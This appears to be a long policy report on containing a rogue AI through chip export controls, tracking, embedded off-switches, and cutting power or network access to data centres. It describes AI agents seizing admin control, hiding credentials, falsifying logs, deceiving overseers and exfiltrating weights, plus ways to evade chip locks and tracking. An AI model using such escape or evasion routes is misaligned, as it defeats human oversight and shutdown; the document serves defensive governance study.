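Fewer than two dozen plants could make chips below 14 nanometres, an industry label for advanced manufacturing, in 2023, according to a count cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). TSMC dominated manufacturing below 7 nanometres, and Samsung and Intel were the only other producers.

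These few companies make a huge number of chips. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, more than double the year before, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). If each chip brought in $50,000, including its share of servers and cables, Nvidia would have sold about two million chips that quarter.

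Figures for installed chips are rougher. In April 2025, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a dataset of about 500 large installations. The United States had roughly 75 percent of their combined computing power and China 15 percent, and companies owned about 80 percent. But the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and secret clusters or those built with smuggled chips are the least likely to appear in it.

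The concentration may not last. China is spending heavily on its own chip industry, and the experts Ansari cites disagree about its progress. One puts Chinese independence "years if not decades away", while another describes Chinese chips that come close to recent Western designs. ASML is barred from selling China its extreme ultraviolet machines but still expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The proposed Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict more chipmaking equipment.

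### Deciding who may buy

The United States has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has changed the terms repeatedly, including several times in the past year.

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department issued its rule in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, buyers had to follow compliance procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed banned.

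Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped the sales. By then about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, because Beijing had restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors. Those chips could run 75,000 copies of a one-terabyte model, at eight chips per copy.

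The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November also extended the licence requirement to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Vanguard USA quotes the stated reason for this as "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments. Holland & Knight says sales to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, except between certain approved parties.

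Such a rule is needed because sellers keep little control over chips after a sale. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes the usual smuggling method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

Several estimates suggest that smuggling is a large business:

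- The Financial Times found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached China in three months of 2025. At $50,000 each, that would be 20,000 chips.
- Grunewald says that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at once.
- American prosecutors uncovered attempts to smuggle more than $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to XTB's *A New Era for Nvidia’s Chips* (2025), a note from a brokerage.
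- In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports.
- At least eight Chinese networks have each made deals of more than $100 million, according to the office of Senator Mike Rounds, quoted in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

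These figures can't be added together because they overlap and some are only allegations. Even the lowest amount matters for containing a model. A single shipment of 10,000 chips could run 1,250 copies of a one-terabyte model. A control that stops 95 percent of smuggling may therefore hold back China's AI industry and still leave a small group with plenty of chips to run a dangerous model.

Export controls also don't apply to chips that stay in the United States, and a licensed buyer abroad can load any open-weight model. To stop a particular copy, a government would have to know where the chips running it were.

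### Registers and inspections

The simplest way to track chips is to keep a register of who has them. The manufacturer would give each chip a serial number and record the first buyer and the address. Every later owner would report when a chip was moved, resold or scrapped, and inspectors would compare the register with the chips they found in data centres. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium in much the same way.

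Inspectors can detect large-scale smuggling by checking a random sample of chips. If 5 percent of the chips at a site are missing, and inspectors look for 60 serial numbers picked at random from the register, the chance that they find at least one missing is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. If only eight chips are missing out of 10,000, the same check has less than a 5 percent chance of detecting the loss, so sampling is a poor way to find the few chips needed to run one copy of a model.

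Smugglers can move serial numbers to other hardware. Ansari discusses one possible defence, a physical unclonable function, which is a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing variations into a fingerprint for the chip. It needs more research before anyone could rely on it to track chips.

The dispute over Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips to China, shows the weakness of a seller's own inspections. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had examined all of Megaspeed's sites and counted every chip. In December 2025 Nvidia promised to return to the sites. In November 2026 it declined to say whether it had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. A seller also has little reason to look hard for violations by a large customer.

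The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would pay insiders to report smuggling. Mangalorean puts the reward at 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. This could help with chips that were never honestly registered. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no financial or shipping records to follow, and that governments may refuse to let foreigners count the chips in their military data centres.

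### Finding a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help prove its own location. A satellite receiver would be easy to fool, so researchers favour a four-step method that relies on the speed of light.

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known address, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends back the result.
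3. The server checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip answered, and stops the timer.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. Suppose the owner says the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark server in Singapore, and the reply arrives after 8 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 1,200 kilometres of Singapore, which rules out mainland China, because even the southern island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds, or about 26 through optical fibre, where light is slower.

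The method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 kilometres, an area that includes both Malaysia and much of China. The chip may have been smuggled, or the data centre may just have a slow connection. The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign, and each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance unless the server can safely subtract it. More landmark servers help because one is then likely to be close to the chip. Ansari reports an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a few dozen servers would be enough, and that setting up and running the system for several years would cost less than $1 million.

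An owner can delay a chip's reply to the landmark server but can't speed it up. Relaying the server's request to a chip in China adds time, so to fake a nearby location a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the server. Disconnecting the chip from the internet is much easier. The authorities then have to decide whether to count a chip that doesn't respond as missing. Doing so would be hard on owners who keep their data centres offline for security.

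Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, launched in 2025, helps customers manage their data centres and can use signal delay to estimate which country a chip is in. By default it doesn't share the location with Nvidia or the American government, according to Infobae. In early November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for Southeast Asian cloud companies that want to be its official partners. On 30 November, under pressure from Congress over Megaspeed, it extended the requirement to specialist AI cloud companies everywhere outside the United States, so that the Commerce Department can audit their chips (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*).

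The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. At the assumed price of $50,000 each, they are worth around 5 percent of Nvidia's quarterly sales. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply. Police who had only an estimate of the country would know that a chip was in Malaysia but not which building to search.

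### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for half a century. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

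The Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad (Eastland), so a company might comply by keeping good inventory records without tracking the chips' location. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

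An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia's own tool has since weakened that objection, at least for identifying which country a chip is in. The Act would help somewhat in tracing exported chips, but it doesn't cover chips in the United States, and these accounts of it mention no government power to turn chips off. The committee's version required the Commerce Department only to study further safeguards.

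### How an embedded off-switch would work

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a chip that stops by default and runs only while it keeps receiving fresh permission. An owner could easily defeat an ordinary remote kill command by cutting the network cable before the command arrived, but cutting the cable to this chip would also cut off its permission to run.

His design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data.

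1. When the chip is switched on, the block starts with a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, which is a random number for one use only. The chip's owner passes it to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuits. If the licence is valid, the block raises its allowance.
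5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its function, and the chip can no longer calculate correctly.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. It has 128 bits, and Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 1 in 10²⁵. The public key only checks signatures, so an owner who reads it out of the chip can't use it to make licences.

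Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. To unlock a chip, an owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

The cut-off would be slower than unplugging a machine. If the authoriser refuses to renew a licence for a day's work, a chip running at full speed stops within a day. But the licence limits operations rather than hours, so a chip running at a quarter of that speed could continue for four days. Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that a network failure doesn't stop lawful users, but a longer licence also gives a dangerous copy more time to move.

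The authoriser also has to know which chips to refuse. If a model breaks into a hospital's data centre, the chips there have valid licences, and the hospital will keep renewing them until someone notices the break-in. The hospital can then switch off its own machines. An embedded off-switch is therefore most useful when the owner doesn't want to stop, such as when the chips were smuggled or someone is deliberately running a dangerous model.

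Other designs are less secure but could be introduced sooner. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposed a licence check in firmware, the basic software stored on a chip. He thought existing chips with common security features, apparently including the H100, could support it within a year. The check would be easier to attack because it sits in one place. In a similar scheme from the research organisation RAND, a chip without a licence would run at 1 percent of its normal performance. A reply that normally takes 10 seconds would then take almost 17 minutes, which would make most uses of a model impractical.

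*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate processor that would monitor everything passing in and out of the AI chip. A sealed enclosure would protect the processor and, if somebody broke in, could erase its keys or permanently disable the chip. The processor could enforce rules more complicated than switching the chip on or off, but all the protection depends on one enclosure, and nobody has shown how much the design would slow the chip down.

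### What exists and what is only proposed

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-level scale. A mechanism is rated "currently deployable" if working systems or prototypes exist, "near-term" if engineers could build it without new research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if it is only a concept. The table gives the ratings for the mechanisms most relevant to stopping a copy.

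| Mechanism | What it controls | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Sale | Currently deployable |
| Inspection of data centres | Location | Currently deployable |
| Chip register | Location | Near-term |
| Signal delay, measured by software | Location | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant location hardware | Location | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switch | Operation | Requires R&D |
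| Remote disabling of exported chips | Operation | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
| Large training runs that several parties must approve with keys | Operation | Speculative |

All the measures rated deployable in this table concern the sale or location of chips. The ratings are based on published papers rather than tests. Since April, compulsory use of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has arguably moved locating chips by software from near-term to deployable. No similar step has brought off-switches closer to production.

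Ansari also cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop controls on the chip itself, and another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use. If they began in January 2027, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. He worries that chip production may have spread to more countries by then, and that a small group of governments could no longer require the design. The firmware version could arrive sooner but would provide weaker protection.

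### Chips that run only approved models

An off-switch stops everything a chip does, including harmless work. Petrie suggests that future work could develop licences that permit only particular model weights. Barnett mentions a similar check as one way to contain a model already in circulation.

A list of approved models would work better than a list of banned ones, because changing one number in a banned model's weights gives the file a new hash that the list doesn't include. The chip would calculate the hash of the weights before running them and reject anything not on the approved list. If someone trained the refusals out of an open-weight model, the altered file's hash wouldn't be on the list, so the chip wouldn't run it.

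That only works if the chip can identify model weights. To a processor, weights, images and weather data are all numbers to multiply. An owner could write an innocent-looking program that reads a banned model's weights as ordinary data and does the same arithmetic. The check would therefore have to cover the program as well as the weights file, plus any small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour without changing its main weights. A chip with permission to train models would be another gap, because training changes the weights in its memory.

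Current technology falls well short of this. Nvidia's H100 has a protected area that can sign a report about what it is running, but Ansari wrote in April that such protection didn't yet cover jobs spread over several chips, as a one-terabyte model's must be. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on inference, finds no production system in which hardware certifies the work behind each output.

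A list of approved models would also be a heavy burden on lawful users, because researchers and companies constantly adapt models and each new version would need approval before it could run. Someone would have to decide what is safe enough, and people could still use an approved model to do harm, because approving the weights doesn't restrict the instructions users give. The method could stop an altered model from running on a new, locked chip, but not on older chips or others without the lock.

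### Nvidia's objections and the danger of stolen keys

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post against backdoors and kill switches. He argued that hackers or hostile governments could find a way to use a built-in switch and disable chips that hospitals, banks and other vital services depend on. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the American government promoted in 1993 and that would have let officials decode messages. A researcher found a serious flaw in it the next year, and the plan collapsed. Reber did not object to optional software that lets customers monitor or lock their own devices.

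Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since buyers may avoid a chip that someone else can turn off. The argument is still strong, because a flaw in millions of identical circuits may be impossible to repair. A bug in a phone's locking app affects only people who chose the app, and an update can fix it.

Petrie's design has no secret command for a hacker to send, and nothing on the chip would let someone create licences. But it still depends on keeping the authoriser's private keys safe. A thief who got them could license every chip and make the switch useless. If an attacker destroyed them all, every chip would stop for good when its allowance ran out. Backup copies protect against destruction, but each one could also be stolen.

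Petrie proposes to divide control among several parties. If five organisations each had a key and any three could approve a licence, an attacker would have to steal three keys to issue licences or destroy three to block them. He also suggests separate keys for different batches of chips, so that a single theft wouldn't affect them all. These precautions make a disaster less likely, but a few organisations could still, by mistake or under pressure, stop much of the world's AI computing within days.

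### China's suspicion of backdoors

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Chinese officials have also argued that monitoring features could let American agencies collect data. XTB notes that nobody has confirmed these claims, but American politicians have made them easier to believe by proposing to put trackers in exported chips.

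Supporters of chip controls reply that buyers could inspect the design. The security parts could use published circuits such as OpenTitan, and independent laboratories could take apart a sample of finished chips to check that they match the design. Governments could also share the keys, so that Washington couldn't turn off Chinese chips by itself. These measures might reassure a country that already wanted a common system, but a country that considers America a rival would have little reason to depend on such a system when it can buy from Huawei instead. Huang long made the same argument against export controls, saying that they hand the Chinese market to competitors.

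If many countries switched to chips without trackers or locks, the controls would cover a shrinking share of the world's computing power. Ansari cites a game-theory model in which very strict export controls speed up the growth of a rival's chip industry and very loose ones encourage smuggling, so moderate controls work best. That is plausible, but it doesn't specify how strict "moderate" controls would be.

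### Owners who tamper with their chips

The owner of a locked chip can spend months attacking it in private. With the right equipment, an attacker might disturb the power supply just as a block checks a licence, or cut and reconnect tiny circuits with a beam of charged particles. According to Ansari, ordinary companies would mostly look for software flaws, well-funded criminal groups could try some physical attacks, and states could use specialised laboratories. He thinks a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, and is more worried that it might introduce a hidden flaw during design or manufacture.

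He also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each security block, because protection against these attacks takes up space. But Petrie's estimate leaves room for larger blocks, since blocks ten times the size would still use only 5 percent of an H100's transistors.

A bigger difficulty is that Petrie designed the system to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. That threshold suits stopping a rival from training a large model, but running one copy of an existing model may require unlocking only eight chips. An attack that would be far too slow for 10,000 chips might be practical for eight. Thousands of separate blocks on each chip would still make unlocking them very hard, but nobody can measure how hard until a prototype exists.

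### Chips already in use

Petrie's security blocks can't be added to a finished chip. A firmware update could add licence checks to some existing chips, but their owners would have to install it, and someone running a dangerous AI model would refuse. Location software has the same problem.

New chips would gradually outnumber the old ones. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that pace continued and every new chip had an off-switch, chips without one would provide half of the total computing power after 10 months, a quarter after 20 and less than 4 percent after four years. That might be enough to limit the training of ever larger models.

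It would help much less against copies of a model that already exists. The old chips would work as well as before, even after new ones had made them a small part of the total. If five million of them remained in use, their owners could run 625,000 copies of a one-terabyte model. Governments could register the old chips, buy them back or wait for them to wear out. The large data centres that hold most of them would be fairly easy to find. Chips that smugglers had already relabelled and resold would be the hardest to recover.

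## Cutting electricity and network connections

A chip without an off-switch still stops when it loses power, so people often claim that someone could always pull the plug on a dangerous AI. Axios objects that there is no single plug, because the strongest systems run across many computers. That is true of a large hosted service, but one escaped copy of a one-terabyte model could run on a single eight-chip machine. Unplugging that machine would stop the copy, but somebody would have to find the machine in time. The building would probably also have its own electricity supply.

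### The escalation ladder

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab on 28 October 2026, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues examine whether American authorities could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its power. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. They put grid disconnection last in an escalating series of six responses because it is the most costly and least precise.

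| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer and the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the network or revoke credentials | The developer and the cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control |
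| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data-centre operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchange points and the building's operator | One connection stays open, or the legal powers don't fit the case |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | The utility, the grid operator and the government | Backup power takes over, or the agent has chips abroad |

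OpenAI stopped its July agents without going beyond rung 3, but rung 1 took it six days.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the authorities might need rung 6. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control. A capable system could bring about all four at once by deceiving the people in charge and falsifying what they see, so planners shouldn't treat the combination as an unlikely coincidence.

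Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, said in November that the July agents had taken over "a big chunk" of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI's account is narrower, but it includes administrator control of an internal service. A company whose agents have administrator accounts can't be sure that its shutdown commands will work. However, the July agents didn't prevent OpenAI's staff from stopping them once the staff had noticed.

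### An agent in a shared data centre

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an imaginary case. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model's weights, trains the model further for commercial hacking work, and runs it as an agent on leased machines in a colocation data centre, where many companies share space, power and cooling. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or its hardware, so rung 3 fails.

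Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a full list of them, so rung 2 fails too. It collects payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring detects nothing.

The building's operator is the most promising party left because it knows which machines the firm leases and can switch them off without affecting its other customers. If it refuses, a court could order it to comply, but that takes time. Colgan and colleagues consider this the realistic route to a shutdown when private firms won't act voluntarily, and call cutting grid power a weak fallback at best.

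The scenario involves a only moderately dangerous system because officials might disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. The system runs on identifiable hardware, which favours a power cut because officials know where to make it. The scenario also leaves out a human who deliberately runs a dangerous model, because a court can order that person to stop. That person may still ignore the order, and a backup power supply would then keep their machines running, just as it would the agent's.

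The study identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty physically locating the agent, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that electricity rules weren't designed for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or for a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

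### How a data centre stays on when the grid fails

Data-centre operators spend heavily to keep their machines running when outside power fails. Typical facilities have several layers of protection, though how long these last varies considerably between sites.

| Source of power | When it takes over | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Immediately | About 5 to 15 minutes at full load |
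| Diesel generators | Usually within a minute | One to three days on stored fuel |
| Generators with fuel deliveries | Before the stored fuel runs out | As long as tankers arrive and the engines hold up |
| The site's own gas-fired plant | It may already be running | As long as gas arrives and the plant works |

The batteries mainly cover the gap until the generators start. The network equipment normally has battery power too, so the line would keep working after grid power was cut. Even if the generators failed, the agent could use ten minutes of battery power to send 750 gigabytes over a 10-gigabit line at full speed, enough for three copies of a one-terabyte model compressed to a quarter of its size.

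With generators, the agent would have far longer, and in one day the same line could carry 108 uncompressed copies. The authorities could stop fuel deliveries, which would eventually shut down a large site. A diesel generator uses roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt data centre would burn about 27,000 litres an hour, most of a road tanker's load. But the site's stored fuel might last for days.

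Governments even rely on data centres' ability to run without the grid. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators, which left more grid power for household air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An order to disconnect a data centre from the grid would at first have much the same effect, because its generators would start and its computers would keep running.

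### The two events in Virginia

Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connections. They presumably mean two in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, reproduced in alchristie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, about 70 data centres switched to backup power when a high-voltage line failed in July 2024, and about 40 did so after another line malfunctioned in February 2025. Those 40 had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes.

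Each time, the grid lost less than 2,000 megawatts of demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes standards for the grid, put the July figure at about 1,500. The data centres' equipment had detected disturbances on the grid and disconnected automatically to protect the computers, without anyone ordering it.

The standards body found that the failing line had caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Protective equipment at some data centres counted the dips and, after three within a minute, switched the site to backup power until staff reconnected it by hand. Operators learned that data centres owned by many separate companies could leave the grid at the same moment because their equipment followed similar rules.

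Electricity generation has to match demand closely, so a sudden fall in demand can damage equipment or cause blackouts, just as a sudden rise can. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states including Virginia, quickly reduced the supply. Mike Bryson, a senior vice president there, said that neither event was an emergency but asked what would happen if 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts of demand disappeared. In an emergency shutdown, the Virginia grid could probably cope with losing one large data centre, but an order to cut off dozens at once could black out the surrounding region unless PJM had time to reduce generation step by step.

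The Virginia events are strong evidence that backup systems work at many sites at once. They don't show how long the sites could have kept running on backup power, because the grid soon recovered and the owners could buy fuel freely.

### Data centres with their own power plants

Cutting off grid power would not affect a data centre that has never been connected to the grid. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes two such gas-powered projects in West Texas. Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt project, and Microsoft is working with the oil company Chevron on one of about 2 gigawatts. According to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*, Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines at its sites, mainly because new grid connections are scarce.

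Energy investor Jigar Shah, quoted in Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), expects that much of the promised off-grid capacity won't materialise. Power engineers also doubt that the sites will meet their reliability targets.

On-site equipment also breaks down. For *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, Malik interviewed more than three dozen power experts, and almost all said the physical strain on AI facilities was evident. Parts of small gas engines had broken off, and one person described cracks in the turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. But the worst strain comes from training, when hundreds of thousands of chips can change their power use together within milliseconds. A copy running only inference on a few chips would put much less stress on a generator, so responders couldn't count on a breakdown to stop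 it.

Shutting down an off-grid gas-powered site from outside would require stopping its gas supply. The pipeline company could close a valve, but like an electric utility, it would first have to receive an order and check it. A site with reserve diesel could keep running after the gas stopped.

### Switching off the machine from inside

Cutting power at the utility is a poor way to shut down a data center because batteries and generators keep the equipment running. Inside the building, a technician can open the circuit breaker for a single rack, and some power strips let the operator switch off individual outlets remotely. Many American computer rooms also have an emergency power-off button, intended for fires, which disconnects the room's equipment from both the grid and the batteries.

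The breakers and emergency power-off button inside a data center work within seconds, and backup power can't defeat them. They also do less harm than a regional blackout. A breaker may affect only one customer, and the emergency button affects every customer in the room, but a blackout cuts power to homes and clinics while the target keeps running on its generators. Police with access to the building would do better to bring an electrician than to ask the utility to cut the power.

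An agent that had broken into a building's systems might lock the doors or disable the remote controls. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes fast physical controls, which only humans can operate, for shutting down energy infrastructure. The same idea would suit a data centre, where a mechanical switch with no network connection could not be hacked. But an intruder or disgruntled employee who reached the switch could also stop any hospital records and payment systems hosted in the building.

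### Disconnecting the network

Disconnecting the network leaves the chips running, but the agent can't send its weights elsewhere, attack outside machines, spend money or receive instructions. It can also be faster than cutting the power, because batteries can keep a machine running through a power cut but can't keep it connected once its network cable is unplugged. Disconnection also preserves the machine's current state for investigators to examine, whereas a power cut erases whatever is in the chips' working memory.

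Colgan and colleagues list disconnection twice. On rung 2, the developer or cloud provider disconnects the system voluntarily, which may take one command. On rung 5, the authorities have to compel others to do it, and the number of parties involved grows quickly. They include transit providers, which carry a customer's traffic to the rest of the internet, and internet exchanges, where many networks connect directly. The colocation operator controls the cables between its tenants and those networks.

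A tenant might have two transit providers in case one fails, a connection to an exchange and a private line to a cloud company. It might also have a mobile modem for repairing equipment when the main network is down. If responders blocked the first four connections but forgot the modem, it could still send a compressed 250-gigabyte copy of the weights in five and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. The colocation operator could find the modem by searching the tenant's racks, but a carrier in another city wouldn't know it existed.

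During the 2011 protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country's networks went offline within half an hour. Noor, a smaller provider that served the stock exchange, stayed online for about three more days. The government had licensed all these companies and could threaten them. An American official who wanted to isolate one building would have fewer providers to disconnect, but would have to find every one serving it and rely on legal powers that Colgan and colleagues call ill-suited, untested or both.

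### What keeps running in an isolated building

Computers cut off from a network keep running unless they need something from outside. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet for about six hours. Its servers still had power, but nobody outside could use Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. Engineers had to go to the data centres in person, and the security measures there slowed them down.

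An agent could keep running in a building cut off from the network if its weights, harness and chips were all inside, and it could delete evidence or interfere with the cooling. If it had already broken into another tenant's server, it could use that tenant's connection to get out, so responders might have to isolate that tenant as well.

If the harness and the model were in different places, cutting the connection between them would stop the agent. But programs that the agent had already planted on outside machines would keep running. For example, a scheduled job on a stolen account might send out data every night without further input from the model.

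Isolation gives responders time to find the right machines and switch them off. Gruetzemacher distinguishes this kind of containment from neutralising the threat, which responders have to do before they restore the connections. Otherwise they would reconnect an agent that had used its time in isolation to prepare for reconnection.

### RAND's options for a global emergency

Cutting the power or network to one building does little against a system already running in hundreds of buildings around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2025) considered three measures against an AI that is spreading worldwide and presents an imminent, catastrophic danger. He looked for measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with global reach.

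#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth releases gamma rays, which knock electrons out of molecules in the upper atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and their motion produces a strong pulse of radio energy. Wires on the ground pick up the pulse as a sudden voltage that can damage the electronics attached to them. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

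Vermeer takes a peak field of 50,000 volts per metre as his benchmark. At that strength, a one-centimetre conductor would pick up about 500 volts, enough to destroy small components. A metal-clad building without windows would cut this to 50 volts by reducing the field tenfold, and concrete also gives some protection. Large data centres may therefore survive better than the power lines that supply them. He considers the real effect practically impossible to know without setting off such a weapon.

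Each weapon's reach is also limited. An explosion below an altitude of 100 kilometres can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

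The weapons would wreck electricity supplies that people need to survive and to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer judges the option highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances. Even that seems too favorable, because an AI with a backup in one well-shielded building could survive the explosions while the hospitals around it lost power.

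#### Shutting down the internet

A global shutdown would aim to stop copies from spreading and coordinating, and Vermeer considers three ways to attempt it. One is to manipulate the routing system, through which networks announce which addresses they can deliver traffic to. False announcements can send traffic to a dead end. In 2008 Pakistan's state telecom company, trying to block YouTube within the country, made it unreachable in much of the world for about two hours. Engineers at other networks then corrected the routes, and they would try to do the same in any shutdown they had not been told about. Many networks have since begun to check announcements cryptographically.

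Attacking the domain name system, which translates domain names into numerical addresses, would break most websites and email. A program that already has the numerical addresses doesn't need the system, so copies of an AI could save each other's addresses in advance.

Physically disconnecting networks would mean closing the stations where undersea cables come ashore, along with major internet exchanges and satellite links. The United States could isolate itself much more easily than it could isolate anyone else. Europe and Asia also have cables over land, and an American order wouldn't stop traffic between Frankfurt and Warsaw.

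Vermeer concludes that an internet shutdown could slow an AI's spread but faces formidable technical barriers and probably wouldn't be complete, because the internet has so many alternative routes. It would also severely disrupt essential services, including payments, deliveries and hospital systems. The people trying to coordinate a response depend on the network too. Copies that had already reached suitable machines could keep running.

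#### AI tools against the rogue system

The third option is to use specialised software against the AI. Vermeer discusses two kinds. "Digital vermin" are programs that would multiply through networks and compete with the rogue system for computing power, while a "hunter/killer" AI would seek out and destroy it. Either could in principle reach machines in unknown locations and do less damage than a nuclear explosion or an internet shutdown.

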